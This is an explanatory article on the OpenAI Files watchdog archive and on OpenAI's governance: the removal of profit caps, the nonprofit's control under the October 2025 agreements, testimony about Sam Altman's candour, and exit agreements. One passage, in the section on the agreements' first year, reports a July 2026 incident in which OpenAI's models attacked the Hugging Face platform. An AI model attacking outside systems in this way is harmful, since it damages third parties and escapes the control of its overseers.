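# The OpenAI Files, a watchdog archive on OpenAI's governance and leadership

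## What the OpenAI Files are and how they were made

*The OpenAI Files* is a website about the governance of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two US watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025. They call it the "most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns" about the company's governance, leadership and culture. They gathered company documents, statements by former employees and press reports, and they argue from these that OpenAI is giving up its founding purpose. The immediate subject was OpenAI's plan to change its legal form, which it was negotiating with two state attorneys general when the site appeared.

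### OpenAI from 2015 to May 2025

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most work that people do, benefits all of humanity. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the charity originally planned to publish its findings royalty-free and did not aim to make money.

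Developing large AI models took more capital than that arrangement could supply, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' profits were capped at no more than 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The reasoning was that a company that automated most human labour might earn almost unlimited sums, and that the public should receive the excess. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, as The Fletcher School recounts, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

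The board used its power over the company once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, according to Deccan Herald's *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*. The board complained that he had not communicated transparently with it, and insiders later gave fuller reasons. More than 700 employees campaigned against the decision, along with investors and Altman, and Techzine reports that he returned less than five days after his dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale then examined 30,000 documents. Its summary, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), blamed a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board. The full findings were never published in a written report, according to Techzine. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The episode showed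 that the nonprofit's board could lawfully remove the chief executive and still be unable to keep him out.

The next year, investors pressed OpenAI to adopt a more conventional corporate structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company switched to ordinary shares and removed its profit caps. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to make the for-profit business a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

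OpenAI withdrew this part of the plan on 5 May 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025). OpenAI said that the nonprofit would control the new PBC and hold a large block of its shares, and attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The conversion to a PBC and the removal of the profit caps would still go ahead.

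The archive came out six weeks after this reversal, so it cannot have caused it. In *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, published in The Verge on the day of the launch, Hayden Field reported that Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and had spent the past month on the report. He therefore began collecting before OpenAI announced the December plan and wrote the report after the May plan was public. Because the May plan formally left the nonprofit in control, the publishers argued instead that its board would still lack the authority to hold the company to its mission.

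### The publishers and their money

Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024 and was still its only employee in October 2025; unpaid volunteers do much of the campaigning. The organisation says it checks whether AI companies keep to their own stated policies and presses them in public when they do not. Another of its projects tracks sixteen technology companies that promised, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their models. It also organised a letter to OpenAI that contained seven questions about the restructuring and drew more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston's model comes from animal-rights watchdogs, whose tactics he discussed applying to AI companies in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*.

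The Tech Oversight Project, based in Washington, has a broader focus. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, wants lawmakers and regulators to treat OpenAI as warily as they have learned to treat the rest of Big Tech. Both groups are advocates, and neither claims to be a neutral research body.

The publishers' funding became a contested question because OpenAI has rich competitors with an interest in embarrassing it. The publishers state on the site that they received no funding, editorial direction or support of any kind from Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. There is some further evidence for The Midas Project, a tax-exempt charity that relies on public donations. Johnston told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, and suggested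 that this was little money for a group backed by Musk. When OpenAI served him with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, in August 2025, Johnston said he would gladly have answered the question about Musk's money with "man I wish", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

That filing covers 2024, so it leaves out the months in which Johnston wrote the report. Even so, a one-person organisation with that income is unlikely to be a front for a billionaire. There is less evidence about the Tech Oversight Project, which named no funders in its press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The denial that it received competitor support rests on the publishers' own statement.

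Musk had a separate, concurrent dispute with OpenAI that did not settle the archive's main question. He invested $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and order the return of up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI's other founders replied that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the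 case on 18 May 2026. Two claims, including one for breach of charitable trust, failed because they were filed too late, and a third failed with them, Field reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out. Musk vowed to appeal, though the judge suggested that the factual basis of the jury's finding would make an appeal difficult, according to DW.

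### What the archive contains

The site runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, and the Tech Oversight Project counts over 200 sources behind it. The publishers sort the material into four areas of concern:

- **Restructuring:** the removal of the profit caps, the pressure from investors to remove them, and the risk that the nonprofit keeps control in name while losing the means to use it.
- **CEO integrity:** complaints about Altman's honesty and management from colleagues at OpenAI and at the two organisations he ran before it, the startup Loopt and the startup investor Y Combinator.
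- **Transparency and safety:** hurried safety testing, and exit contracts that forbade departing employees to criticise OpenAI, on pain of losing shares they had already earned.
- **Conflicts of interest:** investments by Altman and other board members in companies that do business with OpenAI.

Much of the front page consists of short quotations from former senior staff, each with a date and a link to the outlet that printed it. Field describes diagrams elsewhere in the archive of the original capped-profit structure and the proposed one, along with the publishers' "best guess" at the present corporate structure and at Altman's personal investments. These guesses deserve less weight than the diagrams of structures that OpenAI itself announced.

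The most distinctive device is the "then and now" pair, which sets an old company statement beside a recent one. In the front-page example, OpenAI promised to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors" when it announced its capped-profit company on 11 March 2019. In its plan of 27 December 2024, OpenAI explained that a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. Because both statements are OpenAI's own, the comparison does not depend on testimony from people who might hold a grudge against the company.

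By June 2025, however, the December plan was no longer OpenAI's latest position. The quoted sentences were still accurate, because the May plan kept the PBC, but a reader who looked only at the pair would not learn that OpenAI had since agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The publishers address the reversal just above the pair, where they grant that the nonprofit keeps control "in some limited sense", and in their summary of findings, where they argue that the nonprofit's board would lack some of the authority it needs.

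The archive closes with a "Vision for Change" in three areas: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. Across the front page and the press release, the publishers ask OpenAI to:

- keep the profit caps;
- give the mission priority over investors' interests;
- set up oversight strong enough to hold the company to its past commitments;
- vet its leaders for integrity and for conflicts of interest;
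- make binding commitments to distribute the benefits of AI widely.

*‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI* (Shapiro, 2025), an article written with ChatGPT's help, adds a call for clear disclosure of investors' influence and leaders' conflicts of interest. The demand on profit caps is the easiest to test, since OpenAI either keeps the caps or removes them. People can disagree about whether oversight is strong enough or a leader has enough integrity.

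The publishers do not appear to have updated the archive since releasing it. Its front page gives 18 June 2025 as the date of both publication and last update, and the text describes the restructuring as a proposal, although OpenAI completed it in October 2025. The archive is best read as a record of what critics knew and feared in mid-2025.

### Method and limits

Johnston mainly compiled existing material. The sources include corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news articles, and Field noted that The Verge and other outlets had often covered the same matters as separate stories. Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the project, made a similar assessment in *AI #121 Part 2* (2025). A few details about Altman were new to him, but none changed the overall picture, and he thought the site's value was in gathering the material in one place to show to people who had missed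 it.

Compiling complaints is useful because a complaint about one board meeting may be a misunderstanding, whereas similar complaints from people at three organisations over many years are harder to dismiss. But this holds only if the complaints are independent, which a large number of sources does not establish. The front page quotes Sutskever and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati expressing distrust of Altman, but both quotations come from The Atlantic of 15 May 2025, so the reader depends on one magazine's reporting for both witnesses. The selection is also one-sided because the publishers set out to collect concerns, so evidence in OpenAI's favour had no natural place in the collection.

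The evidence for the items also varies a good deal in strength. Mowshowitz reprinted a list of highlights that the podcaster Rob Wiblin had drawn from the site with the help of the AI model Claude. The list includes both a claim about Altman's filings with the US securities regulator, which anyone can look up, and a rumour that Altman might receive a 7% stake in the restructured company.

At the foot of the site, the publishers refer to "publicly documented concerns", and early coverage assumed that the archive was based on public sources. In October 2025, Field reported that the source material also included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company. Such conversations can help a compiler decide which published stories to trust, but outsiders cannot fully retrace how the publishers made their choices. The sources had good reason to want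 secrecy, given the exit contracts that some former employees had signed.

The publishers described the archive in two different ways. Johnston told Field that it was an "archival project" that showed what OpenAI had been like and what it was like now, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. In the press release of the same day, Haworth accused Altman of having "repeatedly lied" to the board, of using his position for his own gain and of declining to spend money on making OpenAI's products safe. The archive's own key findings also include the charge that Altman repeatedly lied to the board, and its introduction calls the restructuring the "final unmasking" of the company.

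Johnston's description fits the dated documents and paired quotations, which readers can check against the originals, but not the summaries around them, which are accusatory. Saying that someone lied implies that he meant to deceive, and the published summary of the only formal inquiry into Altman's dismissal goes no further than finding a breakdown in trust.

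## Company documents on the restructuring, and how it turned out

The archive claimed that the restructuring would remove OpenAI's profit caps, that it would leave the nonprofit with less control than OpenAI said, and that investors had pressed for the changes. Readers can check all three claims against OpenAI's own documents, without relying on unnamed sources or the publishers' judgement. The October 2025 agreements settled most of the questions still open when the archive came out.

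### The removal of the profit caps

When OpenAI (2019) introduced the capped-profit structure, the 100x limit on returns applied only to first-round investors. The company negotiated a cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a plan to replace this "complex capped-profit structure" with one in which everyone holds stock. Ordinary shares carry no limit on returns, so the archive's claim was correct.

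In a letter to employees that OpenAI published with the plan, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI development, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make any single company less likely to earn enough to reach the caps, but that also means keeping them would cost investors little. Investors who want them gone presumably still see some chance of returns above them. Altman also argued for simplicity, which is more convincing because investors can value an ordinary share more easily than a claim with its own negotiated limit.

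The 2019 announcement is weaker evidence of a broken promise than the publishers suggest. The ellipsis in their "then" quotation omits OpenAI's warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". OpenAI had promised to put the mission ahead of returns but reserved the freedom to change its structure, so removing the profit caps does not by itself break that promise. The December 2024 plan for a company that must balance the mission against shareholders' interests is much harder to reconcile with putting the mission first.

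### What the caps were worth

A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose a single investor puts in $10 million under a 100x cap, a case TechCrunch used to explain the structure in 2019. The investor takes the first $1 billion of returns and the nonprofit takes the rest. Under plain equity, the nonprofit receives 26% of all returns, the share it got in October 2025, assuming no later dilution.

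| Total returns | Nonprofit's share under a 100x cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | nothing | $130 million |
| $1.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same when R − 1 = 0.26R, where R is total returns in billions of dollars. This gives R = 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The nonprofit does better with equity if returns are lower than that and better with the caps if they are higher, and the caps' advantage widens as returns grow.

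The comparison therefore depends on how likely enormous returns are. If $500 million and $10 billion were the only possible outcomes, the caps would be worth more to the nonprofit on average once the chance of the larger outcome passed about 2%. At that probability, the nonprofit would still most likely receive nothing. Equity gives the nonprofit something to spend now, whereas the caps were closer to insurance for the public against one company capturing much of the economy.

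OpenAI's actual arrangements were more complicated. The nonprofit also held a capped stake, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for assets, so it could have received profits before every investor reached a cap. The caps may also have been due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to 2023 press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years, which would raise the crossover point and reduce what the nonprofit gave up.

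Critics still think the loss was huge. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz called a calculation that assumed a company worth $30.9 trillion "deeply silly". But he argued that, across possible futures, most of the money OpenAI makes comes as profits above $1 trillion, where the caps would have mattered most. Company documents cannot settle that forecast about AI's economic effects. They do show that the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps in the scenario for which OpenAI had created them.

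### The nonprofit's control

In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction that its critics most wanted to keep.

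After the reversal in May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers described the new arrangement to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in response to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or sell the company. Because the nonprofit alone would choose the board, it would control the PBC in the ordinary sense of the word.

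The same letter, however, supports the archive's concern about the directors' duties. The lawyers confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, whereas OpenAI had told investors in the capped-profit company that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, published by Obsolete, the newsletter that obtained the letter, treats this as the central change. The nonprofit can dismiss directors, but that power does not change their legal duties while in office. Legal scholars found no case in which a court had enforced a Delaware PBC's duty to pursue its stated benefit.

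Obsolete also reported that OpenAI was proposing to abandon a commitment that AGI would belong exclusively to the nonprofit. In their letter, the lawyers promised the nonprofit "access" to the PBC's technology, which suggests a licence rather than ownership.

OpenAI argued that a public benefit corporation would give investors accountability and a familiar form of ownership, while the nonprofit's board would still control the whole organisation. As of June 2025, the documents supported the archive's claim of a weaker duty to the mission, but gave less reason to doubt the nonprofit's power over appointments. The publishers were right to hedge about the nonprofit's power, writing that OpenAI was "potentially disempowering" it.

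### The pressure from investors

The archive's third claim was that OpenAI had admitted to changing its structure under investor pressure. The admission is in the letter to Bonta, where the lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that the money OpenAI did secure was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". OpenAI had already said in its December post that investors needed "conventional equity". PYMNTS reported that the conditional funding was about $19 billion, with a deadline at the end of 2025. According to Obsolete, the Japanese investor SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed.

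OpenAI argued that its mission required this money. The letter cited Google's commitment to spend $75 billion on AI and Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks having a mission-bound company at the frontier is better than having none, but it is less persuasive if raising the money weakens the commitments that distinguish OpenAI from its rivals.

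The lawyers were trying to convince a regulator that the restructuring was necessary, so they had a reason to emphasize the pressure. Obsolete saw a contradiction between their account and a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more than OpenAI sought in its October 2024 round. The two accounts could both be true, since a popular round can still put off some investors.

The investors' aims are less clear. The letter mentions the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and the late-2024 funding terms required OpenAI to remove the caps, which together are good evidence of pressure to remove them. But the letter does not say that investors demanded a weaker nonprofit. After OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from his company's point of view. SoftBank may have cared only about getting ordinary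 shares, or it may have expected the nonprofit's control to make little practical difference.

### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI completed the restructuring after reaching terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out that state's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice issued a parallel statement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the next day. The table compares the terms with what the archive's publishers had claimed or requested.

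| Claim or request in the archive | Outcome in October 2025 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans to remove the profit caps and should keep them | OpenAI removed the caps; the California agreement contains no clause on them | Claim correct, request not met |
| OpenAI should make binding commitments to share the benefits of AI | The nonprofit received about 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion | Partly met, but the nonprofit lost its claim to the excess above the caps |
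| The nonprofit's board would lack some of the authority it needs | The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint PBC directors and can also remove them | Claim too pessimistic about appointments |
| The mission should have priority over investors' interests | Directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and must balance interests in other decisions | Partly met |
| Oversight should be strong enough to hold OpenAI to its commitments | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | Met on paper |

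The nonprofit holds about a quarter of the company's equity, but it controls the board through a separate class of shares, Class N, which carries the power to appoint directors. Fortune (2026) confused equity with control when it wrote that OpenAI had ceded "almost three-quarters of nonprofit control" to investors and employees. That fraction is their share of the equity. Fortune (2025) had correctly described the PBC as still under the nonprofit's control in its report on the completed deal.

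OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. But the nonprofit's power to appoint directors did not change, because the PBC needs its written approval to create other shares with a vote on directors. An exception for one share class applies chiefly in acquisitions.

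The clause on safety and security is the largest departure from an ordinary PBC. When making safety and security decisions, directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This restores the mission's old priority for those decisions, but the clause's scope is uncertain. Moving up a model's release, for instance, is both a commercial decision and a safety one, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions the clause covers.

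Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, called the final deal "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal but maintained that it was contrary to the charitable mission. Both judgements are reasonable, because the nonprofit kept far more than the December 2024 plan would have left it but less than it had under the 2019 structure. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

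### The first year under the agreements

The most detailed account of how the agreements have worked comes from the same campaign. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments:

- **Compliant:** five, including the nonprofit's power over PBC directors and the SSC's authority to halt releases.
- **Presumed compliant:** eight, mostly commitments on which little or no evidence is public.
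- **Partially compliant:** one, on reducing risks to teenagers and others.
- **Potentially noncompliant:** three, on mission-only safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit and the independence of PBC directors.
- **Uncertain or not yet due:** three, on the PBC's board committees, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and the first annual report.

The authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and were never neutral about the restructuring, but their ratings are restrained. They found no proven breach. They raised doubts about safety decisions, based largely on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and about independence, because of directors' outside business interests.

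The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. This testimony weakens Weissman's objection. But Kolter was describing requests that the company accepted, so the committee's power to overrule an unwilling company remains untested. It is also not publicly known which models he meant, why the committee wanted the delays, or whether they came after October 2025.

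The committee also appears to have little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit's grantmaking also started slowly. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of the value of its stake.

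The staffing is thin even though the nonprofit's board has the legal authority to insist on staff for the SSC. Under the California agreement, the PBC must supply the resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree. But in early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the PBC, so they would have to press demands on a company that they also govern.

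OpenAI reduced the overlap slightly on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. His appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published around the agreements' first anniversary. Two of the 11 directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The appointment gives the committee expertise and a member with no duty to the PBC's shareholders, but most directors still sit on both boards.

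The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The restructuring was completed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. It also does not appear to have responded publicly to the September review. When the agreements were new, CalMatters asked the company how it would protect the nonprofit's independence and received no reply.

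OpenAI's planned stock market listing could test the nonprofit's control more severely. In Fortune (2026), a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations urged the US securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's rights will survive the listing. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, but the agreement gives him no explicit veto.

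## Insider accounts and financial ties

The archive's other three areas of concern are Altman's integrity, OpenAI's safety practice and secrecy, and conflicts of interest. The publishers had few company documents on these subjects and relied mostly on what people had said about OpenAI. Evidence is first-hand if a named witness describes what they saw or the document itself is available, second-hand if a reporter relays someone else's account, and inferred if the publishers reasoned from other facts. In May 2026, former executives and directors testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, giving first-hand support to several claims that had been second-hand.

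### What colleagues said about Altman

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project put two remarks about Altman on the archive's front page. Sutskever said he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", and Murati said she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". The archive took both remarks second-hand from The Atlantic, and neither describes an incident that a reader could check.

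The front page also links to a Washington Post report of 8 December 2023. According to its summary, senior employees described Altman as psychologically abusive and complained that he created chaos, and their complaints were a major factor in his dismissal. This account is also second-hand, and the summary does not name any of the employees.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a first-hand account on a podcast in May 2024. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, she said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its board, and that Altman did not tell the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Toner accepted that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for any one incident, but said that after years of such incidents the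 directors could no longer believe him.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their account is a reasonable explanation for the silence about ChatGPT, but it does not address the fund or the safety processes. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, which held $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. He gave up control of it in April 2024. Even if he made no money from it, the directors needed to know who owned it to judge his independence.

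### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on the day the Post's report appeared. In its summary of the firm's review, OpenAI wrote that the old board had not dismissed Altman over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers faulted the old board for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They found that the directors had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

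That last finding does not clear Altman, because a chief executive can mislead a board without obliging it to dismiss him. The summary does not address whether he lied. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, accurately set out the directors' reasons. The lawyers therefore accepted that concern about his candour was the directors' real motive, but not necessarily that he had lacked candour. Fortune noted at the time that the summary gave no explanation of what had caused the loss of trust.

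The archive's publishers asked for a new investigation of Altman, and later reporting gave their request some support. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, an account of a New Yorker investigation, reports that six people involved in the earlier inquiry thought it was designed to limit transparency. Their claim is second-hand, but OpenAI could answer it by publishing fuller findings.

### The New Yorker investigation

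Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published that investigation in April 2026, after interviewing more than 100 people and speaking to Altman more than a dozen times. They obtained about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. One of his lists began with the word "Lying". The papers alleged, among other things, that Altman had offered the same job to two people and had misrepresented safety procedures. The reporters also quoted Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research chief who now runs its rival Anthropic: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

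These documents are better evidence than the quotations on the archive's front page, because Sutskever wrote them at the time and they describe particular events. However, Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the reporters had found no "smoking gun", only many small episodes that colleagues found damning when taken together. The case is hard to judge from outside because much depends on how charitably one reads each episode. Altman told the reporters that he had a tendency to please people and had adapted to changing circumstances.

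Farrow and Marantz also described a little-covered episode in which OpenAI's leaders considered offering AGI to competing world powers, including China and Russia, and some employees threatened to resign. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had discussed, and it never carried the idea out.

The New Yorker's reporters spent months on widespread rumours about Altman's private life, found no evidence for them, and traced some of their promotion to intermediaries of Musk. Altman's departure from Y Combinator remains in dispute. In the OpenAI Files, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project include a claim that the firm forced him out after accusing him of absenteeism and of putting his own enrichment first. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disputed the New Yorker's version of events. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz argued that Graham had misdescribed what the article said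 and had not contradicted it.

### Testimony under oath

Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman displayed a "consistent pattern of lying". He prepared the document at the board's request and said in an earlier deposition that it was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The New Yorker's larger page count may include additional papers.

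In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The archive lists a very similar statement among Altman's alleged lies to the board. Murati was an executive, so her testimony supports the substance of that allegation but does not establish that he told directors the same thing.

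Murati still wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever also changed sides within days of the dismissal, saying he regretted his part in it. The quotations on the archive's front page include neither fact.

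Shivon Zilis, a former director, supported Toner's account of the ChatGPT release. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication to the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony for his side deserves somewhat less weight.

Sutskever and Murati also had interests at stake, since both run AI startups that compete with OpenAI for talent and investment. But Sutskever also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified, so he stood to lose if the company suffered. It is harder to argue that the accounts were independent. Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and both had been documenting his conduct, as had Toner. They may have seen the same behaviour or reinforced each other's interpretation of it.

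Altman denied the charge. Asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe because the case failed on timing. The testimony is strong evidence that senior colleagues thought Altman had misled them, though his intent remains disputed. Murati described a statement that someone could check against the legal department's records.

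The trial also complicated WilmerHale's finding about safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Both accounts can be true if the directors did not think the model was dangerous but worried that they were not getting accurate information about how OpenAI checked its models.

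### The exit agreements

The archive's best evidence on secrecy is OpenAI's exit agreement. A Vox reporter who had seen it described its terms in May 2024. It forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

Vox estimated that a departing employee's vested equity, the shares they had already earned, was likely worth millions of dollars. The company was threatening to take back this past pay in order to secure silence, whereas an ordinary severance deal offers new money for it. Because employees were also barred from mentioning the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was satisfied or merely bound by contract.

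OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. By July 2024, the company had changed its departure process "to remove nondisparagement terms", its spokesperson Hannah Wong said, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. She added that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures covered by law. The archive was right about the agreements, but OpenAI was no longer using them by June 2025.

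It is less certain whether Altman knew about the equity provision. He said that he had been unaware of it, and the archive's publishers reply that he signed company documents authorising it. He had the chance to read the clause when he signed, but he may not have done so. In a court declaration in April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" when he discussed the agreements, according to Fortune (2025). Markov, who now works at Anthropic, was inferring what Altman knew.

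### Safety testing and resources

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024, days after the company launched its model GPT-4o. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had first-hand knowledge of the company's safety work, but his statement is a general judgement without an example.

Two months later, the Sun Journal carried a report that OpenAI's testers had compressed their safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, the company had sent launch party invitations before the tests started. A spokesperson conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The employees had expected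 the model to pass, so their complaint was that OpenAI had set the launch date first and made the testing fit around it.

The New Yorker later reported that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the team Leike led, but four employees said the team received 1% to 2%. OpenAI could refute this with usage records. Until it does, this second-hand figure is probably the best support for Leike's statement.

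Other insider claims were weaker. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees told The New York Times that OpenAI had a reckless and secretive culture. Sherwood News pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the article, about what "some employees believed" Microsoft had done with GPT-4. At the trial, a former employee testifying as a witness conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. That comparison is weak evidence of whether OpenAI met its own standards.

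### Safety and secrecy in 2026

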